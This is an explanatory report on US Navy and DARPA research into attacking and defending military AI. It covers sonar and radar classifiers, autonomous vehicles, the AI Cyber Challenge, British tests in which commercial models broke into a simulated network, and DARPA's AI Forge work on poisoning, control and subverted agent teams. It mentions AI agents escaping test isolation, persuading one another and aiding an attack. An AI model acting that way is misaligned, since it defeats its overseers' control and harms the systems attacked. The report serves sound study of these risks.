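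*Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* (2024), a survey, describes a defence that adds noise to a sonar detector's training data, which improved the detector's robustness by 8.9 percent on a standard accuracy measure. The survey also covers an attack on side-scan sonar, which makes images of the seabed from echoes. The attack is based on a model of how surfaces reflect energy, and its designers compared it with three general-purpose attacks. They concluded that the attack made sonar classifiers significantly more robust, presumably because they trained the classifiers on its altered images. *ROSAR* (2024) also applies adversarial retraining to side-scan sonar and, like the other work described here, is available to opponents.

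Researchers at the University of Southern California and the Army's research laboratory studied how to protect radar classifiers from an enemy who attaches reflectors to vehicles. Their defence, described in *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (2024), uses a network with a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value. If networks drawn from these ranges classify an image differently, the system can warn the operator. It detected over 80 percent of adversarial images, with a false alarm rate below 20 percent. It also marked the suspicious parts of an image, finding up to about 90 percent of the added reflectors.

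This may be less useful in practice than it sounds. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are adversarial. The system catches about 80 of them, but with a false alarm rate of 20 percent, it also flags 1,980 of the other 9,900. Only about 4 percent of its warnings are genuine, and operators might start to ignore the warnings.

### ONR and DARPA compared

| | ONR | DARPA |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Roughly $3 billion a year in total; up to about $1.5 million a year for a university team | About $2 million a year for each known SABER contract |
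| Time horizon | 15-year plans | Four years for GARD; about two for SABER |
| Staff | Some programme officers stay for many years | Programme managers serve for a few years |
| Route to users | Naval prototypes, then the Navy's purchasing offices | Other Pentagon offices, industry and free software |

ONR has not published how much it spends on adversarial AI. Riley rejects spreading money evenly, so dividing $3 billion equally among 63 research areas, which gives about $48 million each, is not a reliable estimate. Older budget documents are not much more specific. For fiscal year 2020, the U.S. Navy requested about $470 million for its main basic research line, which covered about fifteen areas, including AI.

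According to Defense One, the Trump administration wants the military to spend less on basic research and more on applied research. This could make ONR's work on attacking AI harder to follow, because applied projects outside universities face more limits on publication.

ONR's longer time horizon suits research that depends on slow work at sea. Riley's examples of success in Duffie's *‘We Think in Decades’* (2026) go back to underwater vehicles from the 1990s. ONR's staff can also provide continuity. Behzad Kamgar-Parsi, Thomas McKenna and Marc Steinberg oversaw AI topics in both the 2019 and 2025 calls. An officer who stays that long can keep a line of research going through several DARPA programmes, but may also keep backing the same ideas.

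ONR is trying to improve its weak record of getting technology to the fleet. It will assign a scientific adviser to each major purchasing office and keep records of why the fleet did not adopt promising technologies. It will also judge success by whether sailors and marines received something that gave them an advantage, rather than by whether it produced a new prototype. Publishing these records would help outsiders judge whether ONR's AI security research had any effect.

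ONR's Naval Research Laboratory tested a satellite-repair robot with DARPA funding. The laboratory handles about $1.5 billion a year, and its commander said customers set the problem for about 80 percent of the work. Its researchers choose the rest, so roughly $300 million a year supports their own ideas, in fields from AI to spacecraft.

### Research done and checked by AI

ONR also plans to use AI to carry out basic and applied research. It wants AI to search very large numbers of possible solutions and perhaps propose its own hypotheses. DefenseScoop's *ONR launching ‘research by AI’ initiative* (2026) reports that ONR will also give programme officers AI assistants to follow new research, find new research teams and handle routine paperwork. In the same month, the Department of the Navy had a broader strategy to "weaponize" data and AI, as Barrett reported in *Navy develops strategy to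 weaponize data, AI* (2026).

The Office of Naval Research (ONR) lists three possible ways to check the results: human review, experiments and criticism by an independent AI. It worries that human review and experiments would bring back the delays it wants to avoid. AI critics would be faster, and ONR would also use them to check human researchers' work.

The benefit depends on how independent the critic is of the AI researcher it checks. Suppose the researcher produces 10,000 results, of which 1,000 are wrong. A critic that catches 90 percent of the errors leaves 100. If the critic shares the researcher's blind spots and catches only half, 500 remain. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in faced a related problem when they relied on the model that had taken part in the attack.

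AI may speed up research on attacks more than research on defences. An AI can test a proposed attack on a model thousands of times without human help, and a single success proves the attack works. But a defence can pass every test and still fail against an attack nobody has tried. Research on sonar may also gain less, because a simulation cannot fully replace tests at sea.

ONR promises "governance and human oversight frameworks with defined ethical and security guardrails". Its strategy does not define those guardrails or specify who would approve an AI-run experiment and how they could stop it. An AI that searched for new attacks would need reliable isolation from outside systems. OpenAI and Anthropic both failed to maintain such isolation during their hacking tests.

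## How have the two agencies turned AI itself into a weapon?

ONR and DARPA have worked on two kinds of AI that could serve as weapons. One steers drones, ships, aircraft and ground vehicles, and the other finds flaws in software. In public tests, the steering software has mostly decided where to go rather than what to attack. DARPA's recent work on software flaws aims to repair them, but the same systems also produce part of what an attacker needs.

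### Drone swarms and uncrewed ships

ONR's chief, Rachel Riley, counts the LOCUST drones and the ships Sea Hunter and Seahawk among the agency's successes. Duffie reports that she dated LOCUST to 2015 and the ships to 2017.

ONR's LOCUST fires small drones from tubes in quick succession. The drones share their positions, and software keeps them in formation while a person sets the mission, so one operator can control many cheap drones. This might exhaust a defender's supply of interceptors. ONR's early public demonstrations showed launches and formation flying, not attacks. The fleet does not appear to have adopted LOCUST as a weapon.

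Sea Hunter began as a DARPA project to follow quiet submarines, and ONR later took it over. Klare (2023) describes it as a prototype that can travel the open sea for months without a crew. Its software chooses a course and avoids other vessels. By early 2019 the ship had sailed from San Diego to Hawaii and back without a crew, apart from brief visits by technicians from an escort. The Navy has since used Sea Hunter and its sister ship, Seahawk, in exercises, but neither is publicly known to have carried weapons.

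Klare lists Sea Hunter among the autonomous weapons the Navy was testing. That label is debatable, because a ship that tracks a submarine and reports its position leaves someone else to decide whether to attack.

### AI in fighter aircraft

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme has also tested AI in the Air Force's F-16 fighters, where the AI decides how to manoeuvre in a dogfight (Department of Defense, *DARPA Aims to Develop AI, Autonomy Applications Warfighters Can Trust*, 2024). In a simulator contest in 2020, an AI pilot from the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot five times out of five. But the simulator gave the AI exact information about its opponent's position, which real sensors could not provide.

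In 2023 AI flew a modified F-16 in close manoeuvres against a crewed one. Safety pilots sat in the AI-controlled aircraft and could take over. The same year, the Air Force's own research laboratory had neural networks fly an uncrewed jet, the XQ-58A, against simulated opponents with mock weapons.

DARPA's AI pilot remained an experiment. These tests are good evidence that AI can fly a fighter at close range, but they provide little evidence about whether it can tell an enemy aircraft from a friendly or civilian one, which matters more once the weapons are real.

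### RACER's ground vehicles

DARPA started Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency (RACER) in 2021 to develop off-road driving software for any vehicle with suitable sensors. It doesn't need GPS or a mapped route. According to DARPA's *RACER’s finish line* (2026), the software predicts what lies ahead from earlier experience and drives more cautiously when the evidence is unclear. Engineers can retrain it for new terrain in a day instead of weeks.

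In October 2025, Army engineers at Fort Hood in Texas paired a RACER vehicle with a rocket that pulls an explosive line across a minefield to clear a path. The next month, soldiers playing the enemy in a large exercise sent smaller RACER vehicles on long-range reconnaissance. Stuart Young, the programme's manager, said robots could replace scouts who would otherwise go 12 or 15 kilometres into enemy territory.

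The mine-clearing vehicle carried explosives, but the AI's published role was to drive it. DARPA does not report how fast the vehicles went, how often people had to intervene or what went wrong, so its account is weak evidence of the vehicles' reliability. The programme was ending in January 2026. Companies that grew out of it, including Field AI and Overland AI, are developing the technology further, but DARPA did not announce that any Army unit had adopted it for regular use.

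An attacker can also exploit a vehicle's caution, since creating uncertainty may be enough to slow it down. SABER's ground-vehicle exercise measures this effect. Its likely location is Seattle, home to the University of Washington laboratory that Overland AI came from. The target vehicle may therefore use software derived from RACER, though DARPA has not named the vehicle.

### What US policy requires of autonomous weapons

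Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012, is the Pentagon's main rule on weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It does not ban them. Army Recognition reported after a revision in January 2023 that the directive is meant to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It sets no minimum level of judgment, so a person need not approve every target.

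The 2023 version requires several safeguards. In a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote that the procedures ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within geographical limits and allow someone to end an attack. Senior officials must also review a weapon before development and deployment unless it qualifies for a specific exemption, according to DoD ManTech. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that a working group of policy, legal, testing and technical staff advises on which weapons need this review.

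One exemption from senior review covers weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, provided that an operator supervises the weapons and they target equipment rather than people. Breaking Defense quoted an analyst, Zachary Kallenborn, who said this made an armed robot easier to develop. A gun mounted on a vehicle like RACER's to shoot down approaching drones would presumably not need the review.

The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles or cyber tools. The review also comes before formal development, so ONR and DARPA can probably do much of their early research without it.

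On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule before. It is unclear whether the Pentagon issued the update, so the 2023 requirements may no longer apply in full.

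Gallego worried that a rapid update could shorten testing or weaken human judgment. Supporters of the change could reply that rules written in January 2023 need revising to keep up with AI. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the directive's definitions instead of replacing them. A Senate panel has also approved rules on autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*), but this approval does not make them law.

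Meanwhile, the Pentagon is preparing to use far more autonomous systems. In July 2026 Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). In September he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for organising it, according to details obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The military may now be more willing to adopt a research prototype than it was with Sea Hunter.

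### The 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, which ran from 2014 to 2016, openly combined attack and defence. Each team's system examined programs in machine code, wrote exploits to use against its opponents and patched its own copies, all without human help. A system called Mayhem won the final.

The programs ran on a small operating system built for research, which made the contest manageable but meant that a winning system could not be applied directly to ordinary software. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK*, their study of DARPA's later competition, that the teams in this earlier contest also had no large language models.

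### How the AI Cyber Challenge worked

The AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, used real open-source programs and rewarded repairs most highly. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final and received $2 million each (DARPA, 2024). In the final, their systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on commercial language models.

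The organisers planted 63 flaws, most of them modelled on past ones. A typical flaw might be a program that reserves space for 64 characters but copies a longer message without checking its length. The extra characters overwrite other data and may crash the program. The systems generally worked in four steps:

1. Search for a flaw. A method called *fuzzing* runs the program on huge numbers of altered inputs and records any crashes. Language models also read the code for suspicious passages and wrote scripts to generate inputs in the required format.
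2. Prove the flaw with an input that reliably triggers it.
3. Have a language model work out the cause and rewrite the code, for instance by adding a length check.
4. Rebuild the program, try the harmful input again and usually run the program's ordinary tests. If the repair fails, return to step 3.

A proof earned up to 2 points and a patch up to 6. Teams also earned points for judging whether reported flaws were real and for linking related findings. Most awards shrank over time, and teams lost points for inaccurate submissions.

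### What the finalists achieved

Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points and took $4 million. Trail of Bits came second with 219.4, and Theori third with 210.7. Theori was ahead of Trail of Bits before penalties, but its inaccurate submissions dropped it to third and reduced its prize by $1.5 million.

Together, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86 percent, and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA describes the 43 as 68 percent of the flaws "identified", but they are 68 percent of all 63 planted flaws and 80 percent of the 54 found. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams found 37 percent of the planted flaws and patched 25 percent. Part of the improvement may come from changes to the contest that gave finalists fewer restrictions on their computing and let them patch flaws that other teams had found.

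The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these flaws and 11 patches for them. CyberScoop reported that all 11 patches fixed flaws in Java programs, while the six unplanted flaws in C programs went unpatched. Zhang and colleagues, who had access to the organisers' database, later counted 25 such flaws and 12 patches, but they do not explain the difference.

They also tested how hard the planted flaws were to find. Under ideal conditions, an ordinary fuzzer found 34 of the 63, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The finalists found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, and Zhang and colleagues credit language models for most of this advantage.

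Reliability largely decided the ranking. Several systems stopped working partway through the competition, while Team Atlanta's kept scoring. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

Repairs were also a weak point. Zhang and colleagues gave a general-purpose coding agent the proof of each flaw and asked it for a patch. Human reviewers rejected 20 of the 53 patches that passed every automatic check, some because they stopped the crash without fixing its cause and others because they changed what the program did. Team Atlanta's patches were 83.8 percent accurate and Theori's 31.7 percent.

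### What a repair cost

DARPA reported an average cost of about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful proof, patch, report assessment or set of linked findings as a task, so $152 is not the cost of repairing a flaw. Total spending was $359,000, which implies about 2,400 successful tasks. With only 63 planted flaws, many of those tasks must have concerned the same flaws.

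The total works out to about $6,650 for each of the 54 flaws that DARPA says the systems patched (43 planted and 11 real). This is only a rough guide. A single good system might cost less, because the seven systems duplicated one another's work, but the figure also omits the cost of two years of development.

### Where repair can become attack

A repair tool is most useful to an attacker at step 2, when it produces an input that triggers the flaw. According to Trail of Bits (2025), the contest rewarded proving that flaws existed, among other things. A defender needs the input to check the repair, but an attacker can skip the repair, keep the flaw secret and use the input to crash someone else's program.

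To take control of a program, an attacker has to turn a crash into a way of running chosen commands. They also have to reach a real target and perhaps avoid detection. The AI Cyber Challenge required none of this, so its scores do not measure how well the systems could carry out a complete attack.

Leaving out the proof would make the tools less dangerous but also less useful. Three teams' systems could write patches without a proof, but limited how many they submitted because those patches were more likely to be wrong. A published patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw and then attack anyone who has not updated. Military equipment that receives updates slowly could be exposed for a long time.

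DARPA arranged for all seven systems to become free software. This gave maintainers of public software tools they could not easily have afforded to develop, but it also gave attackers the same search and proof methods.

### British tests of commercial models

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published tests of whether OpenAI's models could carry out a complete attack on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the designers left no deliberate way in. They spent five months on the network with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

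GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The GPT-6.2 Astra runs took place between 10 and 13 November, on a version that OpenAI had not yet released.

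| | AI Cyber Challenge final | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Find, prove and repair flaws in open-source programs | Break into a simulated company network |
| AI | Seven specialised systems that used commercial language models | General-purpose commercial models |
| Result | 54 of 63 planted flaws found, 43 patched | All 23 completed runs by the two Astra models succeeded |
| Reported cost | About $152 per successful submission | Median of $168 or $429 per success, depending on the model |
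| Help for the AI | Source code and tools for testing it | Safeguards off, no active defenders and a setup error that gave a head start |

The costs look similar but cover different things, so comparing them does not show which approach is cheaper. The British test also did not measure repair.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that the public version of the model has safeguards. On a well-defended network, 15 hours might give staff enough time to notice an intruder. Although all 12 runs succeeded, the true success rate could be as low as 78 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

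Progress was still very fast. The AI Security Institute reported that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an easier network, which was small and weakly defended, though it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts. The institute had expected Zero Energy to last much longer.

The institute said the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber ability. OpenAI says a model reaches this level if it can either develop working attacks of every severity on many well-protected real systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy is evidence of the second ability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that, on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges but none of the hardest group.

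### What is left for a defence research agency

DARPA would struggle to overtake commercial models. The AI Security Institute sees their cyber skills as increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A company that improves its model for ordinary programmers may therefore also make it better at hacking. DARPA could still pay for the engineering that makes such models reliable, which mattered greatly in its own competition. But that advantage may shrink, because the Astra models built and repaired some of their own tools during the British test.

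Under the White House memorandum, the Pentagon and intelligence agencies are to adapt commercial or open-source models first. They may customise or build their own when security or the mission rules out a commercial product. The memorandum also gave them 120 days to update their buying procedures so that they can get the most advanced models quickly from several suppliers.

A military that buys a model may not be free to use it as it likes. Zero Energy measured the Astra models with their safeguards off, and a military that received only the public version might get much less help with an attack. The Pentagon wants suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association reported that the Pentagon retaliated against Anthropic for refusing contract changes that would have removed safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The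 June memorandum goes further by requiring agencies, with temporary exceptions, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Nguyen and Horowitz note that many people saw this as a response to the dispute with Anthropic.

DARPA aims to build on commercial models instead of competing with them. Its call for proposals, *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (June 2026), seeks ways to organise teams of AI agents for long military missions. The agents could use different companies' models, and each agent would have an adaptor, software that coordinates it with the others and keeps it to its role. DARPA wants the team to keep working even if communications fail, an enemy takes over some agents or an agent develops goals of its own.

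Today's teams usually depend on one central planner, so losing it can stop the whole mission. DICE would have the agents divide up tasks and reach agreement among themselves. Using models from several suppliers could help protect that agreement. A well-known result in computer science is that when agents exchange unsigned messages and some may lie, agreement is guaranteed only if fewer than a third of them are unreliable. A team of ten can therefore tolerate three unreliable agents, but the guarantee fails if four use the same model and one hidden instruction fools them all.

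The adaptor may have the least control over the most capable models. DARPA says the adaptor could monitor the internal activity of models whose weights are public. With closed models, which include the leading American ones, it might have to work through their memory and the text they receive. DICE will test its methods only in simulation. Proposals were due in August 2026, so it is too early for results.

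DARPA also continues to fund offensive cyber research. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military researchers approach industry for artificial intelligence (AI), secure computing, and cyber* describes a call for cyber tools that can outpace people even when the enemy has equally advanced countermeasures. Zero Energy had no active defenders, so the Astra models' success there does not show that they could outpace people against such an enemy.

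## How does DARPA plan to protect the most advanced models?

DARPA plans to protect frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, mainly through a university research programme called AI Forge. DARPA developed it with the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's academic science, and works closely on it with CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. Unlike SABER, the programme covers language models and AI agents.

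AI Forge is about how models behave. The US has so far left the separate problem of stopping thieves from copying models mainly to AI companies and defence purchasing law.

### From the AI Action Plan to 15 challenges

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for DARPA to lead a programme of research into interpretability (explaining why a model behaves as it does), control (keeping a model doing what its operators intend) and adversarial robustness (keeping a model working properly under deliberate attack).

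Eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies met at a workshop in January 2026 and agreed on the main problems. DARPA's *AI Forge* turned these into 15 research challenges, five for each subject. DARPA published the challenges in June 2026 without naming the companies.

DARPA programme manager Matthew Marge said in the joint announcement from NSF that companies had the large models and computing power, while universities did the deeper research and trained the next generation. Some research is hard to do in either place alone.

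DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) asked universities to describe what they could offer. The agency planned several projects a year, each lasting up to a year and costing $750,000 to $3 million or more. It received nearly 130 responses, according to its *AI Forge* web page.

### What has happened since June 2026

Riverside Research, a nonprofit, runs the forum that connects universities, companies and agencies. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the forum's website, each university may submit one short proposal per round, on one challenge. A governing council picks teams to present their ideas at a "Pitch Day" and then selects the winners, who have 12 months to do the work and demonstrate it to the council.

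The first round capped each project's budget at $1.5 million, with computing paid for separately. Five projects at that limit would cost $7.5 million before computing. The projects are unclassified basic research, and teams should release their results under permissive open-source licences. Outsiders will therefore be able to attack the defences and find their faults, as they could with GARD's tools, but opponents will also be able to study them.

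On 26 August 2026, GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. DARPA does not appear to have announced any awards since then.

The research agenda is already in its second version, and GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists its nine challenges. Two broader robustness challenges replace the previous five: keeping a mission on course against adaptive opponents, and keeping AI secure and available after a compromise. A fourth subject, AI assurance, covers how to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change. A new challenge covers controlling AI that carries out research by itself.

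Poisoned data and continual learning are no longer separate challenges, although the broader challenges may include them. DARPA plans to revise the agenda every six months, but a project can last a year, so a team may finish its work after DARPA has dropped or redefined the problem.

### Interpretability and control

DARPA wants interpretability research to identify what causes a model's decisions. Many current methods show only that a feature of the input was associated with a decision. To show that an internal mechanism caused the decision, researchers would have to change the mechanism and correctly predict how the model's behaviour changes.

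Other interpretability challenges include tracing an agent's failure through a long series of actions, sometimes without seeing inside the model, and checking scientific results that human experts can no longer judge. DARPA also wants software that explains models automatically, but warns that such explanations could be fluent and wrong. An operator who believed a wrong explanation might trust the model more than before.

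The control strand aims to keep agents within limits and let people correct them. It includes models that detect their own uncertainty and request help, records of where a system's parts came from, and secure environments that restrict what an agent can do. It also covers ways to intervene while an agent is working and tests that predict how it will behave in use.

### Training on data that may be poisoned

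The first robustness challenge is based on the finding, described earlier, that a small and roughly constant number of poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes. DARPA thinks it is probably impossible to guarantee that internet-scale training data is clean, so it wants models that remain safe even if some of the data is bad.

One approach is to set a mathematical limit on how much any small part of the data can affect the model. A known method for classifiers splits the data into separate parts, trains a model on each part and combines the models' predictions by vote. If a fixed rule assigns each document to one part, a poisoned document can corrupt only one model.

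Suppose there are 1,001 models, and 700 vote for the right answer and 301 for a wrong one. Each corrupted model can switch one vote from the right answer to the wrong one. After 199 switches, the right answer still leads by 501 to 500, but one more reverses the result. The system is therefore safe against any 199 poisoned documents. To be safe against 250, the number that worked in the poisoning study, it would need at least 751 votes for the right answer.

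Nobody could afford to train 1,001 frontier models, and each would see only a thousandth of the data. A solution to DARPA's challenge would have to provide a similar guarantee at a realistic cost, without making the model much worse at ordinary work. The guarantee would also have to hold through every stage of training and against an attacker who knows the defence. DARPA would accept other approaches, such as tests that detect a backdoor's effects when nobody can find the poisoned data, but these usually provide evidence rather than a guarantee.

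### Attackers that learn from each attempt

An AI attacker can try thousands of inputs a second and learn from the replies. The second challenge is to build defences that detect this probing and respond while it is happening. DARPA wants researchers first to model an attacker's knowledge, goals and possible actions over a long campaign. The defence would then use that model to recognise suspicious patterns and choose a response that suits the risk.

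DARPA aims to make attacks more expensive. If an attempt costs one cent and works once in 1,000 tries, a success costs $10 on average. A defence that cuts the success rate to one in 100,000 raises that to $1,000. This might deter a criminal, but a state would pay it for a way into a military planning system.

The defence also needs to detect an attacker who spreads attempts across many accounts, as the operators of the campaign against Claude did. It must do this without locking out soldiers who are just asking unusual questions. An enemy could also trigger the defence deliberately to lock out legitimate users. A convincing test would give an adaptive AI attacker a large budget, then measure the cost of each success and how much ordinary work the defence disrupted.

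DARPA has also funded a project that treats a language model's decisions as a step-by-step conversation, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award*. The team uses reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to help the model keep to its intended goals when someone tries to manipulate it.

### Subverted agents in a group

The third challenge concerns teams of agents in which an enemy controls some members or messages. A subverted agent might feed the others false information. DARPA wants the group to detect and isolate such agents and still carry out its main mission.

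Digital signatures can show which agent sent a message, but not whether an enemy controls that agent. Isolating suspects also creates a weakness. If a team of ten removes any agent that two others accuse, two subverted agents could remove all eight loyal ones. If the designers expect up to three subverted agents, they should require at least four accusers, so that at least one is loyal.

Even this rule fails if subverted agents can persuade a loyal one to join them, and agents in the Hugging Face incident did win one another over. Researchers would therefore have to test persuasion as well as forged messages, and include teams in which every agent runs the same model and so has the same weaknesses.

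DARPA ultimately wants groups of agents that are "architecturally incapable" of being manipulated into catastrophic failure. Establishing that would take a proof covering every action the agents can take, because testing alone could not do it. Such a proof is more realistic for a short list of forbidden actions than for every possible catastrophe.

### Systems that keep learning

Most commercial models have fixed weights between updates, but a system with continual learning, like the sensors described earlier, keeps changing as new data arrives. An enemy could gradually poison those sensors by transmitting the right signals.

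DARPA argues that the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks, so researchers must solve the security problems. It says periodic retraining is often too slow when threats change quickly. It offers no measurements of either the benefits or the risks.

The case for continual learning depends on how quickly the enemy adapts. Suppose engineers need one day to collect new data, retrain a model and test it. If the enemy changes its signals every ten days, the model is out of date about a tenth of the time, and continual learning may not be worth the risk. If the enemy changes them every day, each update arrives too late. Engineers can already retrain RACER's driving software for new terrain in a day, so ordinary retraining may be fast enough for some military systems.

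The risk also depends on what the system does. A receiver that learns to filter out noise may cause little harm if it goes wrong, whereas a weapon that gradually changes what it classifies as a target could kill the wrong people. Once a system has changed in the field, the tests it passed beforehand no longer fully apply.

Engineers could compromise between a fixed model and one that learns freely. The system could save each update but not use it until the new version passes a fixed set of tests. Engineers could also limit how far the model may move from an approved version, or let it adapt only in less dangerous functions. These measures would slow learning but give an attacker less room to exploit it.

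The research challenge is worthwhile even if DARPA's position is wrong for many systems, because armed forces may adopt continual learning anyway. A solution would have to distinguish an enemy's inputs from ordinary changes in the system's surroundings, even when the enemy acts slowly to avoid detection. It would also have to undo the damage without retraining the system from scratch. Undoing the damage is difficult because each update builds on earlier ones, so deleting a poisoned example leaves its indirect effects in place.

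### Tests that officials can rely on

The last robustness challenge is measurement. DARPA wants common definitions, realistic attackers and repeatable tests whose results can justify approving a system for use.

If 300 randomly chosen attacks all fail, a tester can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of attacks of that kind would succeed. This statistic is less helpful than it seems, because an enemy will search for an attack that works and then use it repeatedly. A system with a very low average failure rate may therefore still be easy to defeat.

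A credible test's scores would have to predict results outside the test. For example, researchers could rank ten systems with the test, then have an independent red team attack them using new methods. If the systems that scored best also took the most effort to break, officials would have reason to trust the ranking. Different laboratories should also get similar results from the test. SABER's published plan lacks such an independent check, so providing it could be one of AI Forge's most practical contributions.

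### Do companies neglect these problems?

DARPA justifies AI Forge by arguing that these challenges lack an immediate commercial payoff, so companies leave them "underfunded and under-explored". As a broad claim, this is hard to reconcile with what companies published in 2025 and 2026.

Anthropic helped produce the poisoning result that underlies the first robustness challenge. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind contributed to *The Attacker Moves Second*, the 2025 study that broke 12 recent defences with adaptive attacks. That year, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also described automated attackers they use to find prompt injections against their own systems, and Anthropic published a method for tracing the steps inside a model that lead to an answer. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published detailed accounts of how their agents had broken out of tests.

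Companies have commercial reasons to do this work, because customers will not let an agent handle email or payments if any web page can take control of it.

The companies may not have solved the problems they are studying. The same publications show how easily defences fail and how badly some agents behaved. The companies also choose what to publish and rarely break down their research budgets by topic, so outsiders cannot verify the claim about underfunding.

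The premise is more convincing if it is limited to problems that few customers outside the military share. A company can patch a model on its own servers, but not one on a drone that has lost contact. Companies also have little commercial reason to study agents that move between levels of classified information, or sensors that keep learning while an enemy transmits to them. Military certification and old military computer systems add further problems of this kind.

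The January workshop is weak evidence for either version. The eight companies knew their own research, but they also stood to gain from publicly funded work on problems they share. DARPA tells companies that AI Forge will let them draw on leading university researchers and help shape how the government verifies AI. A better test would be to compare each challenge with existing company research, so that DARPA funds only what is missing. DARPA says it wants to complement commercial work, but it has not published such a comparison.

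### Keeping thieves away from model weights

None of the 15 original challenges deals directly with stopping an intruder from copying a model's weights. The owner cannot take back a stolen copy, and the thief can run the model privately, remove its safeguards through further training and study its internals.

The usual starting point for protecting model weights is a 2024 RAND study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. It defines five security levels by the strongest attacker a system should be able to stop.

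| Security level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking services |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, which its chief executive co-wrote, identifies 38 distinct ways to steal weights and estimates which attackers could use each one. A defender has to consider all of them. If, hypothetically, each route independently gave an attacker a 2 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried all 38 would have about a 54 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

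Level 5 security cannot be added quickly when a model turns out to be dangerous, because it may require specially built data centres, secure hardware and trained staff, which take years to arrange. Strict security can also slow research, since fewer people can work with the weights.

RAND has extended the levels to algorithmic insights, the ideas and methods that make a model work well. Weights are easy to keep in one place, but these insights are harder to protect because they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A rival who overhears a single remark might save months of work.

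### What US defence law requires

Congress addressed AI theft in the defence policy act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1513, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it acquires and to make contractors follow it. The framework must cover model theft, data poisoning, tampering and insider threats. It applies to weights, source code, training data and the methods used to build a system.

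The most capable AI systems take priority. The strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, the government computers used for purposes such as intelligence, weapons and military command. Congress did not use RAND's levels, and its standard does not neatly match any one of them. Congress also told the Pentagon to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development.

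The law covers AI that the Pentagon acquires, so a company's unreleased models appear to fall outside it, even though a foreign intelligence service might want those most.

The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes two other related sections. Section 1512 requires a security policy for all AI used within the Pentagon. Section 6601 directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by states.

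Progress on Section 1513 is unclear. Ferraro (2026) pointed out in *CMMC For AI?* that the section sets no deadline for the framework, only for a status report to Congress by 16 June 2026. The Washington Examiner published *Binders won't stop bullets*, an opinion article on the law, after that date. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the framework.

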